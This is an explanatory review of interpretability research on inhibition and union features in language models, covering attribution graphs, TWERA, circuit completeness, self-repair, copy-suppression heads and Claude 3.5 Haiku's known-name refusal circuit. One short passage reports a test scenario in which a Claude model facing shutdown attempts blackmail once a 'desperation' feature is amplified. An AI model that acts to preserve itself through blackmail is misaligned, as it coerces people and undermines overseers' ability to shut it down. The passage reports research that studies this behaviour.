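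The scores used to prune a graph can also hide suppression of the output. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a node's influence by following all paths to the logits, after either replacing the edge weights with their absolute values or setting the negative ones to zero. Taking absolute values keeps suppressors in the ranking but mixes them with promoters, while zeroing ignores the negative edges. The score weights each logit by its token's probability. If several features have lowered the probability of "year" to almost zero, its logit gets almost no weight, and pruning is likely to remove those features unless they also affect a more probable token. The scores also omit inhibition that works by moving a head's attention away from a word, because the method fixes the attention patterns.

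Connections that appear in the graph still need checking in the model. The researchers compared the graph's influence scores between pairs of features with the effects of ablating the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the replacement network and the real model in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

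### Weighting connections by co-activation

Weights connect features whether or not they are active, so tracing weights can find an inhibited feature without a second prompt. The virtual weight between two features of a cross-layer transcoder is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of what the earlier feature writes in the layers between them. The relevance score for the Othello model is the same quantity, scaled.

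The drawback is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so even features that never fire on the same text can have large weights between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in an 18-layer model, many had no clear relation to games. They therefore tried a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which multiplies the virtual weight V by a measure of how much the two features fire together:

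TWERA = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

Here a is a feature's activation and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by how strongly the target fires. Ranking by TWERA removed many of the game feature's unrelated connections. TWERA also gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, so it does more than filter out interference.

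TWERA also handles inhibition badly, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the source feature fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 4, and the target feature fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 2.

| Relation between the features | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fire together | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fire independently | −1.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
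| Source always turns the target off | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature completely suppresses another, the two never fire together, so the inhibition gets a score of zero. An attribution graph for a single prompt also misses this inhibition. For negative weights, it would make more sense to average the source's activation over tokens where the target's other inputs would have exceeded its threshold. This average would capture the cases where the inhibition changed the target's activation.

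TWERA is more useful for telling apart active features that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, compares two features that fire on the same token in the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Their top examples are similar, and the tokens they raise most are all related to green. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it unchanged. The downstream features that TWERA ranks highest help explain the difference. Feature A connects to features for writing hexadecimal color codes, and feature B connects to features for naming colors, including one that raises "green" as the next word. When the researchers asked for green's hex value instead, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. They say the two features promote or suppress completely different downstream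 features, but they give no example of a suppressed one.

They then tested whether this information helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored each ranking from 0 (the right feature first) to 1 (the right feature last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

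| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the tokens it raises most | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 out of five on average. The improvement may be partly luck, since there were only ten groups, but the usual descriptions, based on reading top examples, did little better than guessing.

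Anthropic also applied the method to "desperation" features. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone plans to shut it down and has an opportunity to blackmail them, and it usually refuses to take part. Adding the vector of one candidate feature made the model attempt blackmail, while the other candidates had no effect. This shows what the feature can do when a researcher turns it up, but doesn't by itself show that the feature causes such behaviour at ordinary activations.

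### Redundant inputs to a union

Ablation can make a union's inputs look unimportant when two of them are active at once, because removing one leaves the other to activate the union. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified which connections the standard experiments miss. They treat each component that receives several inputs as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER, which sums its inputs. They then compare two ways of patching, noising and denoising. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces one activation with its value on an altered text. Denoising starts with a run on the altered text and restores one activation to its normal value.

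| Gate with two active inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect disappears | No change |
| OR | No change | Effect returns |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Most automatic methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss OR inputs. A greedy search tests connections one by one and permanently removes those that seem not to matter. It removes the first input to an OR gate because the second still works, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of the search therefore determines which of the two inputs the finished circuit contains. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients, without removing anything, find neither input.

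Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising patching. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Removing one AND connection changed the output about as much as removing two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

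The combined method also made the results more consistent between runs. The researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the same task, noising alone gave about 510 more differences than the combined method when the search used learned masks, 127 more when it was greedy and 15 more when it used gradients. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits' ability to reproduce the model's output hardly changed. This is expected because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output.

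Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates in this task almost always received inputs from components with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions. So their OR gates mostly describe backup copies of one signal. A union feature collects different cases, and these may never be present together. In that situation the labels can mislead. Suppose a union collects weekday detectors and the normal text contains "Friday":

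- If the altered text has "table" in its place, only the Friday detector matters. Noising it turns the union off and denoising it turns the union on, so the connection gets the label ADDER.
- If the altered text has "Monday", noising the Friday detector still turns the union off, because the Monday detector keeps its normal value of zero. But denoising the Friday detector changes nothing, because the Monday detector already keeps the union on. The connection now gets the label AND.

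The union computes OR in both experiments, but a researcher can't see this from a single pair of texts. They would have to use a different weekday in each normal text and show that each detector is sufficient on its own.

Even when two cases are present, masking is complete only if something flattens the response, such as a later layer that responds only to whether the unit is on. Without such flattening, the output of the simple OR unit described earlier falls from 1.5 to 0.5 when one input is removed and to 0 when both are. Ablation would detect both inputs, though it might make the unit look like an ADDER. A practical solution to masking is to remove all the active detectors together and then restore them one at a time. This takes one more run than there are detectors, so ten detectors need 11 runs, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

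### When later components compensate

Suppression creates another problem for ablation, because later components can respond to the change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple case. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads this output and subtracts 0.7x. If we remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The ablation underestimates the early component's direct contribution by 70% and gives no sign that the later one was suppressing anything. They measure such compensation, called self-repair, as

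self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If an inhibitory feature has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A small rise after ablation is therefore weak evidence against inhibition.

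McGrath and colleagues measured how large this compensation can be in a 7-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's output in turn with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer that supported the leading token, a later attention layer sometimes increased its support for that token. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain the compensation because the researchers trained the model without it.

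Suppression and backup can both produce a near-zero ablation effect. Suppose a component writes x, which normally equals u, and the output is x plus the response of a later component. If the later component suppresses x by always writing −x, the output is always 0. If it is a backup that writes nothing while x = u but writes u when x is missing, the output is always u. Removing x doesn't change the output in either case. To distinguish them, we have to compare the later component's own direct effect before and after the ablation. A suppressor's effect starts out negative and moves towards zero, while a backup's starts near zero and becomes positive.

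Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it. Part of it came from normalisation, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, which lowers the normalisation divisor and raises the logits that remain. They estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warned against treating the number as precise. By the same reasoning, removing a feature that writes against the rest of the stream could increase the divisor, which would hide some of the rise in the logit that the feature was suppressing.

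Another part of the compensation came from a few neurons, many of which had been suppressing the token and did so less after the ablation. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect, but which neuron this was varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out, and later attention heads can compensate too.

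Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation has one explanation: the later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model, and ablation only removes this opposition. The alternative is that a backup switches on once the signal is gone. A single ablation can't distinguish between these possibilities, so they varied the signal in steps.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved the core neurons' activations from their normal value (a dose of 1) through the midpoint (0) to their value on the paired statement (−1). At each dose λ they measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed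 to the right verdict, and fitted

contribution = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the later component works against the core. A backup that switched on at some point would bend the line. In one Gemma neuron, the contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 after a strong enough intervention. Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the results at two doses in between, depending on the model.

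This makes a good case that much of the compensation on this task is suppression already present in the intact model. It doesn't show how common suppression is, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose most raised or lowered tokens included words for truth or falsity. They acknowledge that the intermediate doses show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so a line fitted to ordinary activations can't predict the effect of strong steering. They attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, compared with 30% in the earlier work. The difference may come from the intervention, since moving one or two neurons within their normal range should change the length of the stream much less than replacing a whole head's output.

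### Neurons or learned features

All of these tests require a choice of units. Learned features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they come from a dictionary that only approximates the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features. They used a subject-verb agreement task, in which "The parents" should be followed by "are" rather than "is", and scored Llama 3.1 8B by the difference between the logits of the two verbs. For each of four sentence types, they chose the circuit's units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

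A circuit is faithful if replacing everything outside the circuit with its average preserves this difference. It is complete if replacing the circuit itself removes the difference. Earlier comparisons often treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the output weights mix them together, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's importance with a different method, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed and needs only one backward pass instead of the usual ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

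They also repeated the Dallas example from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using tracing, they found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama, picked 23 by hand, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

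These results are less informative about inhibition. In the Dallas study, the researchers kept a neuron only if its contribution to the combined logits of the top five tokens was at least 0.5% of the total. As written, this rule drops every neuron with a negative contribution. High faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes its suppressors. If a circuit leaves out neurons that together add 3 to the logit difference and others that subtract 3, its faithfulness score doesn't change.

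Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that cross-layer transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure of interpretability and reconstruction in their comparison. But they set weak neuron activations to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the obvious comparison, in which all neurons are kept. Neurons also need no training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

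Neurons and learned features have different weaknesses for identifying unions and inhibition. A negative connection between neurons is part of the model, so it can't be an artifact of absorption, but it may only cancel interference between unrelated concepts that share a neuron. A learned feature is more likely to pass the precision test, but it may miss a case that the model handles correctly. It therefore makes sense to find candidates with learned features and then check the main connections in the neurons. If the neurons that carry a supposed case detector can make the union fire, and removing them stops it from firing on that case but not on the others, the result no longer depends on how the dictionary divided up the category.

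## Neurons and attention heads that lower the logits of particular tokens

The best-documented inhibitory units in language models are neurons and attention heads, which researchers can study without a learned dictionary. Most of these inhibitory units lower the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text.

### Neurons that write against the token they detect

The OPT models are language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their neurons use ReLU, so each one is either on or off at a given token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 5 million tokens through these models and searched the lower half of the layers for neurons that detect the current token regardless of what comes before it.

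They started with neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of the activations. For each neuron, they kept only the tokens that activated it in at least 95% of their occurrences. They then kept the neuron only if the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its activations. These criteria test both precision and coverage, with coverage tested separately for each token, a standard few feature labels meet.

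The largest model had 5,351 of these token-detecting neurons, and most of them detected several forms of one word. To see how these neurons affect the output, the researchers ranked the vocabulary tokens by how closely they matched each neuron's output vector, as Geva and colleagues had done, but they also examined the lowest-ranked tokens.

| Layer | Tokens that fire the neuron | Among the tokens it raises most | Among the tokens it lowers most |
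|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles", "Title" | "holder", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
| 5 | "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather", "Weather" |
| 10 | "school", "schools", "schooling" | "district", "girl", "boy" | "school", "schools" |

Token-detecting neurons raise the logits of plausible next words, such as "patterns" after "weather" or "district" after "school", and lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. Over 80% of those studied had output vectors that pointed against their triggers, though the triggers weren't always the tokens they lowered most. One neuron activates on "he", "him" and "himself", but the four tokens it lowers most are all spellings of "his".

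A random vector would point against a given token about half the time, so 80% is clearly more than chance. This pattern may not be specific to token detectors, though, since most of the neurons that Oh and colleagues studied had write vectors that pointed against their read vectors.

The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding but has to end as a prediction of the next token. The embedding stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, which is probably why some neurons and attention heads lower the current token's logit. This matters most in models with tied embeddings, which use the same vector to represent a token in the input and to score it in the output. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression*, these models start with a strong bias towards repeating the current token. For example, if the embedding has a length of 3 and the final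 normalisation divides by 2, the embedding adds 9/2 = 4.5 to the token's own logit, which multiplies its odds by 90. Removing half of the embedding reduces that factor to about 9.5.

Researchers had assumed that later additions to the residual stream simply obscure the current token, but Voita and colleagues argued that the model removes it explicitly. McDougall and colleagues showed that removal can be harmless in GPT-2 small, which has tied embeddings. When they subtracted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The first MLP had already written its own version of the token to the stream, so the token's identity was still available to later layers. The experiment therefore does not show that those layers can do without that information.

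The evidence for the OPT neurons comes from their activations and output weights. Voita and colleagues didn't test the claim by switching neurons off and measuring how much of the token remained in the residual stream. Since these neurons are in the lower half of the network, their main effect may be on later layers that read the token's direction, and the lower logit may be a by-product.

### Negative name movers in GPT-2 small

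Attention heads can suppress tokens from further back in the text. A head has two sets of weights with separate functions. The query-key (QK) weights determine how much attention it pays to each position, and the output-value (OV) weights determine what it writes when it attends there. At position D, the head adds

Σ A(D, S) × W_OV x_S, with the sum over all positions S up to D

to the stream, where x_S is the stream at position S and A(D, S) is the attention from D to S. The attention values are positive and add up to 1. The sign of the head's effect on a logit therefore comes from the OV weights and what they read.

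In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, in which John gives a drink to someone. Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name's logit was higher than the repeated name's 99.3% of the time, and 3.56 higher on average. To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, replacing only a head's direct contribution to the logits with what the head wrote when the same sentence contained three unrelated names.

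For three heads in layers 9 and 10, this replacement sharply reduced the difference between the two logits. These heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. For two other heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), the same replacement increased the difference. The researchers called these heads negative name movers because they had been making the correct answer less likely.

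In a second test, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at each name after the first MLP by a head's OV weights and checked which tokens this would raise most. For the name movers, the name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time. The negative name movers would lower the name's logit about as reliably. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' OV weights, the name was among the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

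This circuit also has four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They reduce the later name movers' attention to "John" instead of lowering a logit directly.

Faithfulness scores can fail to reveal that a circuit is missing its suppressors. A simpler version of this circuit, without the negative name movers and the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's average logit difference, while the version that included them was off by 0.46.

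### Copy suppression

It seems strange for a trained model to contain heads that lower the right answer. McDougall and colleagues found an explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about names. The head lowers tokens that earlier layers predict by copying them from the text, and in the name task the copied token happens to be correct. They called this copy suppression. On the text "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

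1. Earlier components copy "love" as a candidate for the next word, so the stream at "and" contains something close to the unembedding vector of "love".
2. The QK weights of head 10.7 match this prediction with the earlier position that contains "love", and the head attends there.
3. The OV weights turn what the head reads there into a vector that points against the unembedding vector of "love". The logit of "love" falls, which leaves more probability for "war".

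The head lowers a token's logit more when earlier layers predicted that token more strongly. Suppose full attention to "love" would lower its logit by 3. If a strong prediction attracts 40% of the head's attention, the logit falls by 1.2, and if a weaker one attracts 10%, it falls by 0.3. Without any prediction of "love", the head attends to it very little. Copy suppression is therefore also a source of self-repair, because removing the components that copied the token also reduces its suppression.

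The researchers tested the second and third steps over GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary. For the attention step, they used each token's unembedding vector as the head's query, as though the model were predicting that token and nothing else. In 95.72% of cases, the best match was a position containing the same token. The match was weaker when they used ordinary token representations on both sides, so the head doesn't just match the current token to earlier copies of it. For the writing step, they computed what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, this was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head gave a position more than 10% of its attention.

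They then measured how much of the head's behaviour these two steps explain. In their ablation, they kept the head's contribution from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. From each contribution, they kept only the part that lowered that same token. They compared the resulting output with the original model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

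effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head wrote gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it could draw on gave 95.2%.

A head can get a fairly high score without being a copy suppressor, because the same two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads. In a stricter test, the researchers calculated the head's attention using only the directions of predicted tokens, and this recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related forms of each word and fitting two numbers per token raised this to 61%. So the head lowers copied tokens, but its attention depends on more than the simple version of step 2 describes. The researchers also said they couldn't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

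Removing the head's direct effect makes the model worse on average. The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three conditions for copy suppression. In one, the text "A university in Beijing" continued with "Northeastern", and the head lowered the logit for a second "Beijing". The head hurt almost as many predictions as it helped, but its average benefit was larger than its average harm.

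McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) connected these heads with anti-induction heads, which other researchers had found in larger models, in the published version of *Copy Suppression*. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an anti-induction head lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would copy. Heads that did this also tended to lower the logit of the correct name in the name task. Copy suppression predicts both behaviors, but it would be hard to explain the effect on random tokens by anything specific to names. McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion, but the heads were weaker in larger models.

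### How suppression develops in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied whether copying or suppression develops first. A finished model doesn't show the order, so they used Pythia models, whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training. They tested models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the name task and recorded how often each one ranked the correct name above the repeated one.

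All three started near 50%, fell well below it, and later rose to nearly 100%. The 160M model reached its lowest point, 31.7%, at step 2,000 of 143,000. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period, even as it got worse at this task. The dip also appeared in nine other 160M models that differed in their random seed, data order or starting weights, and their lowest points averaged 27.7%.

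The researchers first identified attention heads that pushed the model towards the repeated name at the low point. They then replaced these heads' output at the end of the prompt with their average output on prompts in which no name repeated. This moved the logit difference towards the correct name in every model, by 0.80 at 160M, 0.29 at 410M and 0.38 at 1B.

That result shows that the heads did harm, but not that they were copying. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing it with what the heads would have read if another name had been there. The original name's logit fell and the substituted name's logit rose, so the heads were carrying the identity of the name they read.

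At the low point, the head that later did the suppressing had very little effect. To identify this head, the researchers took each fully trained model and replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. They chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name, then traced it back through training.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
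| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second mention of the repeated name, at the low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same, after training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Direct effect on the repeated name, at the low point | −0.03 | −0.005 | −0.03 |
| The same, after training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Logit difference after training, model intact | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
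| Logit difference after training, head replaced by its average | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.63 |

In the 160M model, the head's attention to the repeated name rose to 84.9% by step 3,000, as the model's performance recovered. The direct effects in the table are projections of the head's output onto the name's unembedding direction, so they don't test the head's importance. The 1B head has the largest projection, but replacing it changed the logits least. With the head replaced, the models still ranked the correct name higher in 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, so other components also contribute.

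In a better causal test, Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head into the same place in an earlier checkpoint, when the model was at its low point, and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference changed from negative to positive at all three sizes, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads closed no more than 11%. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 still left the 160M model below 50%. The early head therefore still had to learn where to attend and what to write, and wasn't just a weak version of the later one.

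Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs developed in a similar order. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. After training, the same replacement reduced the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. The researchers didn't show that the same copying mechanism caused the early errors in these models.

These suppressing heads lower the wrong answer's logit, while GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the right answer's. It isn't clear that both use copy suppression. A head could lower the logit of "John" because earlier layers are predicting "John", or because "John" has appeared twice. In the trained Pythia models, changing the first MLP's output reduced the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name (from 93% to 68% in the 160M model), but the researchers couldn't identify the path from the MLP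 to the head. One could test the two explanations by removing the copying heads' output in the trained model while leaving the repeated name in the prompt. The suppressing head's attention to the name should then fall sharply if it uses copy suppression, and hardly change if it detects repetition.

### What the suppression is for

A text that mentions Beijing is more likely than other texts to mention it again, but rarely as the next word. An early head that copies by raising the logits of every recent word will therefore often be wrong, and a later head can reduce the loss by lowering those logits. McDougall and colleagues proposed this as one of three speculative theories of why negative heads form, and suggested checking whether these heads appear along with copying. The Pythia results fit this theory, because copying was already harmful before suppression developed. But Dahiya and Blondin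 point out that the training data could also explain this order, and that testing whether copying caused suppression would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

A second theory is that these heads correct overconfidence. Wang and colleagues had speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, because confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose a model gives a copied token a probability of 95%, but the token is right only 80% of the time. Treating every other token as a single alternative, the expected loss is

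−0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.64

Lowering the token's logit by about 1.56 reduces its probability to 80% and the expected loss to 0.50. A head could therefore be useful even if it lowered the correct token's logit most of the time.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the output less certain, while most other heads make it more certain. They measured overconfidence by comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often it was right, and found that head 10.7 reduced overconfidence more than any other head. They also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts the rest of their account and is probably a slip. They warned that the head might reduce overconfidence only as a side effect of suppressing bad copies.

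Overconfidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, for two further reasons. First, a head can attend only to tokens in the text, so copy suppression can't correct a confident prediction of a word that hasn't appeared. Entropy neurons are better suited to that because they flatten the whole distribution. Second, the 160M Pythia model wasn't confident about the names when its suppressing head developed. At the low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4%, and on almost 99% of prompts the model's top prediction was neither name. The model might have been overconfident about other text at the time, but there is no sign in these prompts that suppression began as a way to correct near-certain predictions.

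The third theory extends the explanation for the token-detecting neurons to attention heads. In a model with tied embeddings, the current token's embedding pushes the model to repeat that token, and negative heads might form to cancel this push. The researchers found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 models with tied embeddings, but they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate input and output embeddings. Tied embeddings may therefore strengthen suppression, but they aren't necessary for it. The theory predicts that negative heads attend mostly to the current token early in training, and the researchers suggested checking this.

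All three theories predict the same exceptions, so the tokens that head 10.7 fails to suppress don't help to choose between them. Many of these tokens are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". An earlier occurrence of a function word is little evidence of whether it will appear again, so there is no reason to copy it. Function words also have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which would make the model less confident about them and weaken the push from tied embeddings.

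Suppression can also be described as cancelling the output of earlier components, and this description is well supported for the negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers fully control how the negative heads behave in the name task. But the most obvious signal, the part of the name movers' output along the correct name's unembedding vector, was slightly less important than the rest of their output. Cancellation also describes how a negative head works without explaining why it is useful. Unlike the clean-up heads that Janiak and colleagues studied, head 10.7 removes part of a prediction that depends on the text. This can improve the output only if the original prediction was too strong.

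On current evidence, correcting crude copying seems the best explanation for head 10.7 and probably for the Pythia heads. This correction would also improve calibration. The token-detecting neurons need a different explanation, because they respond to the current token whether or not the model is about to predict it.

### One token or a class of tokens

Among these cases, the token-detecting neurons come closest to being both union and inhibitory features. The "school" neuron fires on several forms of the word and has a single output vector, so any of these forms lowers the logits of both "school" and "schools". But we don't know whether separate detectors make it fire or it responds to one direction that the embeddings of all these forms share. Comparing its input weights with each form's embedding, after removing what the embeddings have in common, would help distinguish these possibilities.

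Head 10.7 affects far more tokens but isn't a union feature. When it attends to a token, it lowers that token's logit, and this holds for about 42,600 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The head writes a different vector for each token it suppresses. A union feature would write the same vector for "love" and "Beijing", and later layers couldn't use that vector to distinguish them. The negative name movers also lower the logits of the names they attend to, and the Pythia heads appear to work the same way, although the experiments on them tested only names.

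The head's output groups tokens to some extent. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most, but wasn't first. In 90% of them, the token lowered most was a closely related form, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". Some of this overlap is unavoidable because related words have similar unembedding vectors, but the researchers thought this similarity couldn't fully explain it. Attending to one earlier token can therefore lower the logits of several related tokens.

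## Features that inhibit other features: known names and refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A feature can lower a logit indirectly, by inhibiting another feature that would have raised it. The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline a question about a person. In their account, the model declines by default, and features that fire on familiar names turn that default off.

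### Declining by default

The researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. Michael Batkin is an invented name, but sentences like this usually continue with a sport, so pretraining rewards a guess. When they asked the same thing as a user's question and requested a one-word answer, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him. Fine-tuning trains the model to avoid guessing when it answers as the Assistant, so they looked for the mechanism that prevents the guess.

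In an attribution graph traced back from the first token of the apology, features for sports excite features that raise the logits of sport names, as one would expect if the model were about to guess. But a group of "can't answer" features promotes "I apologize" more strongly. These features fire on text where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to answer. The apology only needs a higher logit than the sport names, so nothing has to lower theirs.

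Two groups of features excite the "can't answer" features. The first group fires on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. The second group, the "unknown name" features, responds to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names. Since a first name is enough to start exciting them, the "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default.

The researchers concluded that the model's "can't answer" features are active by default. The positive connections from the conversation features support this, but they don't show that the conversation features could activate the "can't answer" features on their own, because the "unknown name" features also activated them in the Batkin prompt. A more direct test would be to remove whatever inhibits the "can't answer" features during ordinary requests that contain no names, and check whether they fire.

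### The same question about Michael Jordan

The model answers "Basketball" when "Jordan" replaces "Batkin". The two questions differ only in the surname, so general features for first names, questions and sports can't explain the different answers. The "can't answer" features were either off or weaker on the Jordan prompt than on the Batkin prompt. Features for Michael Jordan excited a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which had negative connections to the "can't answer" features.

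Neither prompt alone is enough to find this inhibition. On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features are on, but the features that could inhibit them are off, so the graph contains no inhibition. On the Jordan prompt, the inhibitors are on, but an attribution graph leaves out any "can't answer" feature that they have turned off completely. The researchers had to find the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt, then calculate their inputs on the Jordan prompt. If they had started from the Jordan prompt, they could have explained "Basketball" through features for Jordan and for sports without noticing that the model first had to suppress the features that lead to an apology.

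The "known entity" features seem to be both union features and inhibitory features. They appear to respond to many familiar names, and they inhibit the features that start an apology. They therefore affect the logit of "I" indirectly.

A union feature would also reduce the number of connections here. Suppose the model has features for 1,000 familiar people and ten "can't answer" features. Connecting each person to each "can't answer" feature would take 10,000 negative connections. With one "known entity" feature in between, the model would need only 1,000 positive connections and ten negative ones.

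### "On unless any known case applies"

The logic of the circuit is

can't answer = NOT (known person 1 OR known person 2 OR ...)

InceptionV1's detector for black-and-white images has the same form, with colors in place of people, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute the OR in a separate step.

A small invented circuit shows how this could work. Let K be the activity of the "known entity" features, which is 1 for a familiar person and 0 for an unfamiliar one. Let N be the activity of the "unknown name" features and C the activity of the "can't answer" features:

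N = ReLU(1 − K)

C = ReLU(2 + N − 3K)

The 1 in the first line is the excitation from any name, and the 2 in the second is the excitation from any conversation. Suppose the logit of "I" is 2C. The highest logit for any sport is 3 for Batkin, from the word "sport" alone, and 5 for Jordan, because features for Jordan also raise "Basketball".

| Prompt | K | N | C | Logit of "I" | Logit of best sport | Result |
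|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Declines |
| Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Answers |
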